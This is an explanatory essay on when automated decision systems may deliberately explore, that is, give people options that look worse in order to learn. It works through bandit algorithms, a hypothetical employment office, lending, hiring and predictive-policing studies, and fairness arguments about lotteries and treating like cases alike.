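# When AI systems may experiment on the public: the legitimacy of exploration in automated decisions

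## What does it mean for a decision system to explore?

A decision system explores when it chooses an option, or treats similar people differently, to learn from the result rather than because the option currently looks best. It exploits when it chooses whichever option looks best on present evidence. Any system that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and learns from the results must divide its decisions between the two. Websites have done this for years when picking headlines and advertisements, and a visitor who sees the duller headline loses almost nothing. The same methods can govern loans, benefits, tax audits, hiring and medical treatment, where a person who receives the less promising option may lose money, work or health, and most of what the system learns will help someone else.

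The mathematics of exploration began with clinical trials. In 1933 Thompson devised a rule for dividing patients between two treatments during a trial, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the field's original application as the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would produce useful data while doing patients as little harm as possible. The term "multi-armed bandit" comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and has to find the one that pays best, using his own coins. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options, receives only the result of the option chosen, and adjusts its later choices. Each option is called an arm, whether it is a slot machine, a drug or a training course.

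### An employment office with two programmes

A hypothetical employment office serves 12,000 jobseekers a year and sends each of them to one of two programmes. Programme A is long established and places 30% of its participants in work. Programme B is new, and the office's evidence suggests that its placement rate is either 20% or 36%, with equal probability. Its expected rate is 28%, so B looks slightly worse than A.

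A greedy system, which only exploits and never deliberately explores, sends all 12,000 people to A and does the same the next year. Nobody attends B, so nobody finds out which of the two possibilities is true.

Suppose the office tries B on 200 people. We would expect 60 of them to find work in A, and either 40 or 72 in B, for an average of 56. The trial therefore lowers the expected number of placements by four, and the whole loss falls on those 200 people, who each have a 28% chance of a job instead of the 30% the office could have offered. If B turns out to be better, the gain goes mainly to people who come later.

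Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, the total shortfall of its results against always having chosen the best option. As Slivkins defines it, for T decisions,

R(T) = μ\* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the average result of the best option and μ(a₁), μ(a₂) and so on are the average results of the options that the algorithm actually chose. Regret uses the true success rates, which the office does not know when it decides. If B really places 20%, the 200 people in B add 20 placements to the regret. If B really places 36%, they add none, and every person sent to A adds 0.06. The cost of four placements is a different quantity. It compares B with A on the evidence available beforehand, which is the comparison the office has to defend to the people it sends.

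Regret is also only a total, so 200 people who each lose ten percentage points count as much as 2,000 people who each lose one. Slivkins mentions, as a technical refinement, that a designer may want to spread regret evenly over the rounds and avoid spikes. In a public service each round is a person, so this choice also affects how the losses are shared among people.

### Three ways to explore

The simplest method is called epsilon-greedy. At each decision, the system has a small probability, ε, of picking at random among all the options with equal odds. Otherwise it picks the option with the best average so far. An office with two programmes and ε set at one in thirty would make about 400 random picks a year, and half of these would assign people to B, roughly 200 people spread through the year.

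Epsilon-greedy explores without regard to how much is left to learn about each option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy system would stay with the first practically forever. But the third might well be better, and a system with many decisions ahead of it should find out. The second is almost certainly not the best, yet epsilon-greedy gives it as many exploratory trials as the third. When the trials are on people, some of them get a worse option and nobody learns anything useful.

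Upper confidence bound methods, UCB for short, deal with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Slivkins presents, the system tries every option once and then gives each a score:

score = average result so far + √(2 log T / n)

Here T is the number of decisions planned, n is the number of times the system has already chosen that option, and log is the natural logarithm. The system picks the option with the highest score. An option can score highly because it has done well or because few people have tried it, and in Slivkins's view either is a good reason to choose it. With 12,000 decisions planned, the three options of Russo and colleagues would score about 0.74, 0.54 and 2.34. The system chooses the third, barely tested option and keeps choosing it while its bonus shrinks. If that option's success rate stays at 40%, it will have had about 165 trials before the 600-in-1,000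 option scores highest again. The option that scored 0.54 gets no further trials.

UCB involves no chance, except perhaps to break ties, so two identical jobseekers can end up in different programmes merely because one was further back in the queue. The textbook bonus is also large, because the formula uses no prior knowledge of B and has to allow for any success rate between 0 and 1. If B really places only 20%, UCB would send around 940 of the year's 12,000 people to B, resulting in 94 fewer placements. Designers can shrink the bonus, and the experiments in *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) set its constant by a rule of thumb that has worked well in practice. Whoever picks the constant decides how many people will receive the option that looks worse.

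Thompson's rule of 1933, now known as Thompson sampling, chooses each option in proportion to the probability that it is the best. For every option, the system keeps a probability distribution over the success rates that the evidence still allows. At each decision it draws one rate from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. It then observes the result and updates that option's distribution, which narrows as trials accumulate. In the example from Russo and colleagues, the system chooses the well-tested favourite about 82% of the time, the barely tested option 18% of the time and the clearly worse one practically never.

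At the employment office, Thompson sampling would begin by sending half of all jobseekers to B, because B has an even chance of being the better programme, although its average is lower than A's. That probability would change quickly once results came in. If ten people finish B and two find work, it falls from 50% to about 35%; if four find work, it rises to about 73%. But the rule itself doesn't limit how many people go to B while the office waits for results. If the first results take three months, some 3,000 people will have arrived and 1,500 of them will have gone to B, with 30 fewer expected placements than if they had gone to A.

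### Fixed odds and moving odds

A randomized trial also assigns people by chance, but usually with odds that the researchers fix in advance. For example, half the people get A and half get B until the trial ends, and then everyone gets the better option. Slivkins describes an algorithm like this, which tries each option a set number of times and then sticks with the best. He calls its performance during the trial phase "terrible" because it keeps trying each option at the same rate, however badly one is doing. With adaptive assignment, such as UCB and Thompson sampling, the odds change as results come in. Epsilon-greedy is only partly adaptive, because the option it favours can change but its random picks remain evenly spread.

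Adapting exploration to earlier results saves people from bad options, and the saving grows with scale. Ignoring slow-growing logarithmic terms, the guaranteed upper bound on regret grows with T to the power of two thirds for epsilon-greedy and with the square root of T for UCB, where T is the number of people served. Serving eight times as many people therefore multiplies the bound by four for epsilon-greedy and by about 2.8 for UCB.

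Changing the odds midway achieves this saving, but it can bias the comparison if conditions change too, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) explains. A bandit algorithm that does not account for this can produce poorer results overall. Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that both place 20% of people in winter and 40% in summer. In winter the office sends 900 people to A and 100 to B; by summer it has moved to 500 each. Over the whole year A has placed 380 of 1,400 people, or 27%, and B has placed 220 of 600, or 37%. B looks ten points better because a larger share of its participants arrived in summer. The difference would disappear if the programmes were compared within each season, but a simple bandit algorithm compares running averages.

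Fixed and moving odds also differ in the kind of equality they offer. Ex ante equality means equal chances before the assignment is made. Ex post equality means equal treatment, or equal results, afterwards. A trial with even odds provides ex ante equality but gives up ex post equality of treatment, since half the people go to each programme. A lottery can count as fair in the ex ante sense, and Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, give the example of the United States Diversity Visa Lottery, in which everyone who meets the minimum criteria has the same chance. Adaptive assignment weakens ex ante equality too, because a jobseeker who arrives in March may have a 50% chance of going to B while someone just like her in October has a 10% chance. Under UCB there are no odds to compare, because it doesn't assign people at random. The greedy office treats everyone alike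 by sending them all to A, although only three in ten of them find work.

### Choosing treatments and choosing people

The employment office chooses what to do to each person, and the person who takes part in the exploration is also the one who stands to lose. Other systems choose among people, and when they explore, the losses fall on others. A hiring system explores by inviting a candidate it rates lower, or has little data on, ahead of one it rates higher. The invited candidate is better off, but the employer risks a weaker hire and the higher-rated candidate loses an interview.

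The two kinds of system also learn differently. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) studies problems in which a weighted sum of recorded features predicts each result. A hiring system can apply one set of weights to every candidate, so one recruit's performance helps it rate all the others. An employment office needs separate weights for each programme, so the results of a thousand people in programme A don't help it predict results in programme B.

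Lending and parole also involve selective feedback, which means the system gets outcomes for only some of its decisions. A lender learns whether people repay the loans it granted, as Kannan and colleagues note, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. A parole system records reoffending only among prisoners who go free. The employment office has a milder problem, because it gets a result for every jobseeker, but only for the programme that person attended. A lender that keeps refusing a certain kind of applicant gets no results for that group, and so no sign that it may be wrong.

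To explore, such a lender must grant some loans that its model would refuse. This sometimes helps the applicants, but Card and Smith point out that a loan can severely harm someone who cannot afford it. Exploration in parole decisions benefits the prisoner but puts strangers at risk.

### Error, inconsistency and research

Exploration can look like error to an outsider. An office makes an error when it sends people to A because it mistakenly believes that A is better for them. When it explores, it knowingly chooses the option that looks worse, and its belief about which option is better may be accurate. An official can defend an honest error by saying that the office did what it thought best for the person, but cannot defend exploration that way.

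Officials also differ in their habits. One caseworker may choose A for a client when another would have chosen B, so the client's treatment depends on which caseworker was available. To the client, this can feel just like random assignment, but nobody varied the treatment in order to learn, and often nobody keeps the records that would make learning possible.

Like an exploring system, a trial run by outside researchers varies treatment on purpose. But the trial normally has a written protocol, a planned number of participants and an end date, and it often starts from policy equipoise, meaning reasonable uncertainty or disagreement among experts about which policy is better. An exploring system works inside the ordinary service and may never stop. The office that is supposed to help the jobseeker also learns from her, though she came to find work, not to join a study.

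Five researchers at Microsoft discussed this last feature in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas, Crawford, Diaz and Wallach, 2016). They noted that computer scientists had long run large experiments on users, and that experiments on platforms such as Facebook had already caused controversy. They argued that systems which experiment autonomously carry risks of their own and had received too little attention, even though companies were already trying out the techniques on a massive scale. They considered the matter urgent because it affected infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare, and they warned that some common remedies might not work on such systems. The slides for their talk group the concerns under three principles from research ethics: respect for persons (protecting users' autonomy), beneficence (minimizing the risk to users) and justice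 (distributing that risk fairly). Regret, as bandit researchers define it, covers at most part of beneficence.

Two years later, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, listed the need to explore among the causes of unfairness in machine learning, alongside biased data and models that fit the majority best. It raised two ethical questions about exploration. The first is when the burdens on individuals fall disproportionately on a particular group. The second is about a ban on exploration, which also needs to be justified. If we think it immoral to give any patient a treatment we believe inferior, how much does this slow learning, and does the delay produce another kind of unfairness?

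Kannan and colleagues write that exploring in decisions about people means sacrificing one individual's well-being for the possible future benefit of others. They allow that this can be repugnant, as when a doctor knowingly assigns a drug that appears inferior on current evidence, but add that a system that never explores can fail catastrophically to learn. Card and Smith also see some appeal in a duty to improve one's understanding of the world rather than only act on existing beliefs. But they ask who gets to decide how much present sacrifice a future benefit justifies, and they want a high standard for any policy that places a definite burden on people now for a possible later gain. They think medicine can meet that standard because people agree on its ends, findings carry over from one patient to another, and established safeguards protect participants. They doubt that most social policy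 resembles medicine in these respects.

One of the 200 comes to the employment office because she needs a job. The office estimates that she has a 30% chance of getting one through A and a 28% chance through B. The woman ahead of her in the queue goes to A, and there is no relevant difference between them. May the office send her to B, knowing that it expects this to lower her chance by two percentage points, because doing so may help strangers who come later?

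## What is lost if a system never explores?

If the office is not allowed to send her to B, it is not allowed to send anyone there. Its estimate for B will then stay at 28% forever, just below A's 30%, even if B is the better programme.

The trial on 200 people would almost settle whether B is better than A. We would expect 40 of them to find work if B is worse and 72 if it is better. The office should adopt B if at least 56 find work, because at that point B's expected rate overtakes A's. The two expected results are far enough apart that, with this cut-off, the office would pick the wrong programme less than 1% of the time.

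If B turns out to be better, each of the 11,800 people still to come this year gains six percentage points. The expected gain is therefore

0.5 × 0.06 × 11,800 = 354 placements

against an expected cost of four placements during the trial and about five more from the small risk of a wrong choice. These are averages over two very different outcomes. Half the time the office loses 20 placements and learns that it was right all along. The other half of the time it gains 12 placements during the trial and 708 afterwards.

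The figure of 354 assumes that results arrive at once. If they take three months, the office will have seen 3,000 people by then, and the first year's gain falls to 270. From the second year on, the gain is 360 a year. The trial makes up for its lost placements once about 135 more people have followed the 200. Even if the office gave B only a one-in-twenty chance of being better, the trial would still come out ahead within the year, with an expected loss of about 18 placements and an expected gain of about 34. The trial is valuable because the office is uncertain about B. If the office knew that B places 28%, a trial would lose the same four placements and gain nothing.

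### How errors stay in place

Under selective feedback, a system tends to correct estimates that are too optimistic, while those that are too pessimistic usually last. A lender that overrates a group of applicants lends to them, suffers defaults and corrects its estimate. If it underrates a group, it keeps refusing them and so gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) works out what this means for a lender that keeps retraining a model on its own loans. In the paper's example, a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7, so lending is worthwhile if the applicant has at least a 70% chance of repaying. A lender that knew everyone's true chances would do best with a fixed cut-off at 70% and have no reason to randomize, but a real lender has to estimate those chances from the people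 it has already lent to.

Suppose a lender starts too strict and lends only to people with credit scores above 700. People just below the line would repay 80% of the time, which would earn the lender 0.1 per loan, but it has no record of this. Kilbertus and colleagues call a change to the rule "non-exploring" if everyone refused under the old rule would still be refused under the new one. They prove that a lender that starts too strict and makes only non-exploring changes never reaches the best rule, however many loans it grants. Some common learning methods behave this way once they fit their training data perfectly, because they revise a rule only when it makes mistakes on that data.

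The proof does not cover every greedy lender, because a model can extrapolate from people above the cut-off to people below it. To test this, Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using FICO credit scores, with starting cut-offs between 500 and 800. For each cut-off they drew 10,000 scores, fitted a model to the repayments of those above it, and used the model to set the bank's new rule. Lenient starting cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal lending. Cut-offs of 650 and above produced rules that were essentially useless, and collecting more data under the same cut-off did not help.

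Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The lender can then correct for its selectiveness by weighting the results. If it lends to one in twenty people in some range of scores, it counts each of their repayments or defaults twenty times. The researchers prove that data gathered this way are enough to identify the best lending rule. The odds don't have to be even, and the lender doesn't strictly need chance, since it could approve every nth application. One version approves everyone the model expects to be worth lending to and randomizes only among the rest, so no promising applicant loses a loan to exploration. The drawback of weighting is that it makes the estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted loans can swing them.

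In a simulation of parole decisions, based on records from Broward County in Florida, fixed cut-offs did slightly better than exploring rules at first. After 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules had the better average results since the start. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between white people and others. The simulation treats the records as the full truth, although Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records are probably affected by selective feedback too.

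A system that randomizes can still go wrong if it misreads the results. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area. A ball drawn at random decides where the officer goes, and if the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. More visits to an area therefore lead to more recorded crime, which leads to more visits. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the 11% rate ends up with nearly all the patrols.

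Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared two areas with many past incidents. If patrols had been divided in proportion to drug use, the area with more of it would have received 57%, but the model sent 100% there. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this effect, since police learn of them whether or not an officer is nearby, but does not remove it.

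Kannan and colleagues cite this work as a case of what happens without exploration. In the model, however, the officer visits both areas at random, at least at first. The system errs by treating its crime records as if it had sent officers to both areas equally often. Suppose the officer spends 90 days in one area and 10 in the other, and finds a crime on one day in ten in each. The records will show nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to the patrols, 90% of them in the first area and 10% in the second, which leaves an average of 0.9 in each. When they filtered the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing system, in this way, its simulated patrols fluctuated around the right proportions. They warn that the correction may fail unless officers still visit both areas sometimes and find crime at its true rate wherever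 they go.

A group can also drop out of the data because it is small. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) describes a hiring market in which one firm after another hires one person from a pool of candidates, and all firms share the records of earlier hires. The firms have no prejudice, and the majority and minority groups are equally able. But references and grades can mean different things for different groups, so the firms estimate the link between qualifications and skill separately for each. A few unlucky early hires from the minority can then make the whole group look less skilled than it is.

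When each round has one candidate from each group, the firms eventually correct the error, because at some point the majority candidate is poor enough that a firm hires the minority candidate instead, and all the firms learn from the result. When there are many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks good, and the firms may never hire from the minority again. Komiyama and Noda prove that this can happen when one minority candidate faces more than log₂ N majority candidates, where N is the number of hires, and that its probability shrinks at most slowly as N grows. For a thousand hires, this imbalance, which they call small, is at least ten to one. In their simulations, which had two minority candidates per round, the minority was rarely shut out when there were also two majority candidates, but it was shut out more often as the number of majority candidates grew to 10,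 30 and 100.

They show that a temporary subsidy for hiring people from little-known groups prevents this. Firms receive it only until they have enough data on the minority that ordinary variation among candidates will lead them to keep hiring from it unsubsidized, and the total cost hardly grows with the number of hires. They also find that requiring every firm to interview at least one minority candidate breaks the cycle, but if the rule stays in force, it keeps displacing stronger majority candidates after the firms have learned what they needed to know.

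### Exploration in a company's hiring records

These results come from theory and simulation. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 real job applications to a Fortune 500 company in the United States, for posts in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejects 95% of applicants on their résumés and hires about one in ten of those it interviews. Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each pick as many people as the recruiters had from the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. The greedy algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of ending up in the job. The exploring algorithm used a UCB method to add a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the data.

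| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The algorithms' hire rates are estimates because the algorithms often selected applicants whom the recruiters had rejected and who were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred how these applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar records. This works if the recruiters noticed nothing important that was missing from the records, which is plausible because they never met the applicants and used largely the same information. The company also decided whom to hire, so any bias in its interviews affects the hire rates.

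The table is stronger evidence against the recruiters' choices than for exploration. The greedy algorithm has the higher estimated hire rate, and Li and colleagues suggest that the exploring one may have picked some weaker candidates in order to learn. In that case, the five-point gap is the loss from exploring, and the company should recover it later through better choices. Neither algorithm showed any sign of learning over these 16 months, although their estimated hire rates were about the same by the end. The design may partly explain this, because the algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The loss is also uncertain, because among applicants who were actually interviewed, those whom only the exploring algorithm favoured did at least as well as those whom only the greedy one favoured.

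To observe learning, Li and colleagues had to change the data. In one simulation they made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm detected the change quickly. The greedy one detected it much later because it chose so few Black applicants to begin with, which is another form of the employment office's problem.

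Exploration more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, a result that does not depend on a simulation. Nobody had told the algorithm to aim for diversity, but part of the increase came from bonuses tied to race itself, which equality law may restrict. Without access to race, ethnicity and gender, the exploring algorithm still gave 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. Li and colleagues also tried a greedy algorithm with a quota that matched the applicant pool, and its estimated hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attributed this to the quota requiring about the same number of minority candidates in every batch, however strong or weak the batch was.

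### When a greedy system learns anyway

So far the employment office has had one estimate for each programme. Suppose instead that it predicts each person's chances separately, and B looks slightly better than A for people under 25. A greedy office will send them to B. It will learn about B from their results without giving anyone an option that looks worse. If the results are good, the office may raise its estimate of B for older people too.

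Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a condition, covariate diversity, under which a greedy system can learn enough without deliberate exploration. Whatever the system's current estimates, the people it sends to each option must still vary in every recorded respect that matters for the prediction. With two options and this much variety, a greedy system's regret grows no faster than that of the best exploring methods. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) goes further, showing that where the data are diverse enough, greedy choice nearly matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by other researchers in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.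 A designer who adds exploration by default may therefore be imposing losses for no benefit.

Kannan and colleagues consider the condition restrictive, because it implies that even the best possible rule would regularly use both options. They make a weaker assumption, in which an adversary may choose everyone's features but a small random disturbance is then added to each. A greedy system can then learn without any starting data if one set of weights applies to everybody, as in hiring, but it first needs some results for every option if each has its own weights, as at the employment office. The number of results required doesn't grow with the number of people the system serves. Without them, the system can make mistakes it never corrects, and its regret then grows in direct proportion to the number of people.

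Unless another office has already run programme B, the office still has to explore at first, because it can get its first results for B only by sending people there. The theorems support keeping exploration short, but they give little reason to skip it when an option is new.

These guarantees also don't cover some situations that matter in public decisions. In the hiring model of Kannan and colleagues, the system must choose someone in every round and so always learns something, but a lender can refuse an applicant and learn nothing. The guarantees also weaken as people become more alike. Halving the random disturbance makes the bound on regret four times as large. Diversity among individuals does not protect a group that is heavily outnumbered. In Komiyama and Noda's model, candidates vary a good deal and firms begin with some data on both groups, yet the minority can still disappear from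 the hiring records.

An office usually can't tell in advance whether its data are diverse enough. Bastani and colleagues propose a method called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy, keeps testing whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they are not. This limits exploration to cases where there is some evidence that it is needed. When the test fails, the people in charge can also drop the neglected option instead of exploring it.

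### Learning from differences between officials

An organization may already be treating similar people differently without meaning to. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, applicants went to résumé screeners at random, and a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Some applicants therefore got an interview only because they had a lenient screener. A strict screener would have rejected them, so their results show how such applicants do when they are interviewed.

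Li and colleagues used these borderline cases to check their algorithms. An estimated 8.5% of the people whom the exploring algorithm scored in the top half got the job, against 6.3% of those in the bottom half. For the greedy algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are small compared with their margins of error. The greedy algorithm's scores differed more clearly by race and ethnicity. Only 4.5% of the borderline applicants it scored highly were Black or Hispanic, against 13.9% of those it scored low. The applicants whom strict screeners chose also did no better at interview than those whom lenient screeners chose, which suggests that the extra strictness was not finding better people.

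The employment office could do the same with its caseworkers. Suppose that jobseekers go to whichever caseworker is free, and that one group of caseworkers sends 10% of clients to B while another sends 30%. If B places 36% of its clients, whichever clients are sent there, the first group will place 30.6% of its clients and the second 31.8%. Dividing the 1.2-point difference by the 20-point difference in the use of B gives B's true advantage, six points. The office can learn this without giving anyone a worse option for the sake of research.

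But this is a slow way to learn. A difference of 1.2 points is hard to tell from chance variation, so the office would need about 9,000 clients in each group to bring the risk of a wrong choice below 1%. It would take a year and a half to see that many jobseekers, whereas a trial needs 200. If B is worse, many jobseekers will have gone to B in the meantime.

If difficult clients tend to go to the most experienced caseworkers, or if caseworkers who favour B are also better at finding people jobs, the office will credit B with effects that have other causes. Even with random assignment, comparing officials provides evidence only about people on whom they disagree. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the bank has no repayment records for such applicants.

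Automation can remove this source of knowledge. When a single greedy system replaces forty caseworkers, it treats identical clients identically, so the accidental variation disappears, along with the unfairness it caused. The office can still study its old records, but they become less informative each year as programmes and the labour market change. They are also no help in judging a programme that no caseworker has used.

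## Does exploration break the rule that like cases be treated alike?

The woman the office sends to B can complain about the two percentage points. She can also complain that the woman ahead of her went to A, although they do not differ in any relevant way. Under the principle that like cases be treated alike, an official who treats two people differently must be able to name a relevant difference between them. *Randomizing Law* (2011), by Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, quotes the legal scholar Maurice Rosenberg, who thought that random experiments might inevitably conflict with this principle.

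Unlike a careless official, an office that explores breaks the principle deliberately. It needs similar people in both programmes so that it can tell whether a difference in results came from the programmes or from the people. Improving the experiment therefore means treating people differently who are even more alike.

One answer is that the difference in treatment does no harm in itself. *Foolish Consistency* (Peters 1996) criticises the idea that courts should follow precedent for the sake of equality. It argues that when two people in the same position are treated differently, at least one of them has suffered an injustice, which would be just as bad if the other person didn't exist. On this view, whether the office wrongs the woman in B doesn't depend on how it treats the woman in A. If it owes every jobseeker the programme with the best prospects, it wrongs the woman in B, and would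 wrong her equally by sending everyone there. If it owes her only a reasonable programme, and B is reasonable, she has no complaint.

This argument misses a complaint about exploration that depends on comparing people. When an office may reasonably use either programme, both women can receive acceptable treatment, but one can still ask why she, rather than the other, has to take the option that looks worse.

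### Equal chances and the reason a loser is owed

The usual reply to her is that a lottery treats everyone equally ex ante. If the office fills 200 places in B by lot from the year's 12,000 jobseekers, everyone has a one-in-sixty chance of going there. Before the draw, everyone's chance of finding work is about 29.97% instead of 30%. Abramowicz and colleagues add that arbitrary treatment is often more troubling when it isn't random. They cite the death penalty in the United States, which has fallen disproportionately on the poor.

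Drawing lots equalizes chances only among the people in the draw. If the office runs a quick trial on the first 400 jobseekers, with half in each programme, each of them has a 29% chance of finding work, while those who arrive later have a 30% chance or better. To give all of the year's jobseekers the same chance, the office has to spread the trial over the whole year, and then none of them benefits from the result.

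Equal chances do not always satisfy people either. Abramowicz and colleagues recount that in 1982 a New York commission removed a judge from office for tossing a coin to choose between a twenty-day and a thirty-day sentence. Any defendant in the same position would have had the same chance of the shorter sentence, but a coin toss could not justify the ten extra days.

Spiekermann (2021) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that whoever runs a lottery owes the losers a reason to accept the result. Equal prior chances are not enough, because it must also be true that the loser could easily have won. He imagines an official who settles a dispute between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to Dutch universities. The numbers came from a fair draw, and everyone has since forgotten them. But the loser's number sent him to Groningen instead of Amsterdam, and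 with a better one he would have had different friends and partners and a different life. It is far-fetched to tell him that he could easily have won, because he would have been quite a different person if he had. The official could avoid this problem by tossing a coin instead.

An employment office should therefore make a new draw for each trial. Sorting people by a number they have had for years could also make the same people lose every time. UCB makes no draw, so the office can tell a jobseeker who just missed A that she might easily have arrived a minute earlier, but staff who understand the algorithm could arrange the queue to favour certain people.

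"You could easily have gone to A" explains why the loss fell on her rather than someone else, but not why anyone had to lose. Spiekermann reports wide agreement that a lottery is appropriate only when a good cannot sensibly be divided and there is too little of it to meet every claim. A programme with more applicants than places meets this condition. But programme A has room for everyone, so people lose only because the office wants to learn about B.

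### When do equal chances satisfy equal claims?

The philosopher John Broome gave the main account of why lotteries can be fair. His *Selecting people randomly* (1984) begins with the ordinary case of scarcity, in which there is not enough of a good for everyone who could receive it. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out the theory as Broome developed it in that paper and a later one.

On this account, a person has a claim to a good if someone owes it to her in particular, as parents owe their children attention. Benefit to other people is also a reason to give her the good, but it gives her no claim to it. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. Because fairness depends only on how people are treated relative to one another, it is perfectly fair if everyone with an equal claim gets nothing, however bad that may be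 in other ways.

On this theory, a lottery is always second best, because it gives people equal chances but gives the good to only some of them. It is fairer than handing the good to a favourite, but less fair than giving everyone the same amount, even if that amount is zero. A lottery is justified when the benefit of distributing the good outweighs the remaining unfairness, but Broome offers no formula for weighing the two. Piller contrasts the theory with a more generous view, on which an equal chance is itself an equal share of the good, so a fair lottery leaves no unfairness. He objects to this view that when two people divide a cake, nothing remains to be handed out, but when they "divide" a prize into chances, one of them still gets the whole prize.

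Suppose each jobseeker at the employment office has an equal claim to the programme that the office rates best. The greedy office satisfies all these claims. The exploring office gives 200 people less, so it acts less fairly. Choosing those people by lot reduces the unfairness but does not remove it, though a lottery is still much better than choosing the 200 people least likely to complain.

Broome accepts that fairness can give way to other considerations. A doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, but not all three, should treat someone, although treating nobody would be perfectly fair. The same reasoning seems to favour the trial, since the office expects to lose four placements if it spreads the trial over a year, and then to gain about 360 a year. But the doctor departs from equality to help people who already have a claim on her, while the office does so mainly to help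 people who have not yet come to it. Those people will have equal claims when they arrive. If B is the better programme, a greedy office will treat them all perfectly fairly but give each of them a worse chance than it could have offered.

Much depends on what the jobseekers have a claim to, and Piller notes that the theory leaves this kind of question open. If they have a claim to a programme that is reasonable on present evidence, a 28% chance of work may satisfy it as well as a 30% chance, and there is little to object to in a trial with equal odds. That reading is plausible when the gap is two points and the office is unsure about B, but it would not be if the office knew that B placed only 20% of jobseekers in work.

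Claims can also differ in strength. A man whose savings run out next week may have a stronger claim to A than someone with a working spouse. Broome suggests weighted lotteries, in which people with stronger claims have better odds but those with weaker claims still have some chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. If you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger, he asks why we should run even a one-in-a-thousand risk that I get it. Piller replies that on Broome's theory, properly understood, the person with the stronger claim should get the medicine when the difference is that large, and that a weighted lottery makes sense when the claims are close. An office that followed this advice would give A to people with much more to lose, without including them in its trial, and would give people with slightly more to lose better odds of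 A. It would then learn less about how B works for both groups.

### Checkerboard laws and the need to learn

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised another worry about treating people differently for reasons that have nothing to do with them. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he imagined a legislature that settles a dispute over abortion by banning it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd years. He called such laws "checkerboard" statutes and asked why they seem so clearly wrong.

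As Peters recounts Dworkin's reasoning, injustice in the results doesn't explain what is wrong with the checkerboard law, because whichever uniform law is the unjust one, the checkerboard does less injustice than that law would. Equality doesn't explain it either. If we could rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, we should rescue them, even if only luck decided which, rather than leave them all to be tortured. Nor does it seem to matter that legislators voted for something they thought unjust, since we would dislike the law just as much if a computer had compiled it from opinion polls. Dworkin concluded that governments have a separate duty, which he called integrity, to act on one coherent set of principles towards everyone. The checkerboard law violates this duty because any principle that supports the rule for one group of women is inconsistent with the rule for the other.

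An office that sends two jobseekers in the same circumstances to two different programmes may seem open to Dworkin's objection to laws that treat like cases differently. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that Dworkin had political compromises in mind and never considered that such a law might produce useful information. They argue that in an experiment a single principle, the need for information, justifies both treatments. The office can tell both jobseekers that it does not know which programme is better and can find out only by using both.

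They also use this principle to decide when an experiment should not start and when it should end. Nobody should run a randomized test of parachutes, because we already know that they work. Once one option is clearly better, it is "immoral and inefficient" to keep giving people the other. The period in between is awkward, because the evidence favours neither option at the start but shifts with every result. An office cannot appeal to the need for information if it never analyses its results or has already decided to adopt B whatever they are. It also cannot defend the random picks that epsilon-greedy keeps making after the answer is clear, unless it has reason to think that the answer may change.

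But it may matter who needs the information. A lender might charge one applicant 9% interest and an identical applicant 12% to find out how much borrowers will tolerate. Both rates follow from the same principle, since the lender wants to know which earns more. That consistency doesn't help the borrower paying 12%, and what the lender learns from her may even raise the rate for the next borrower.

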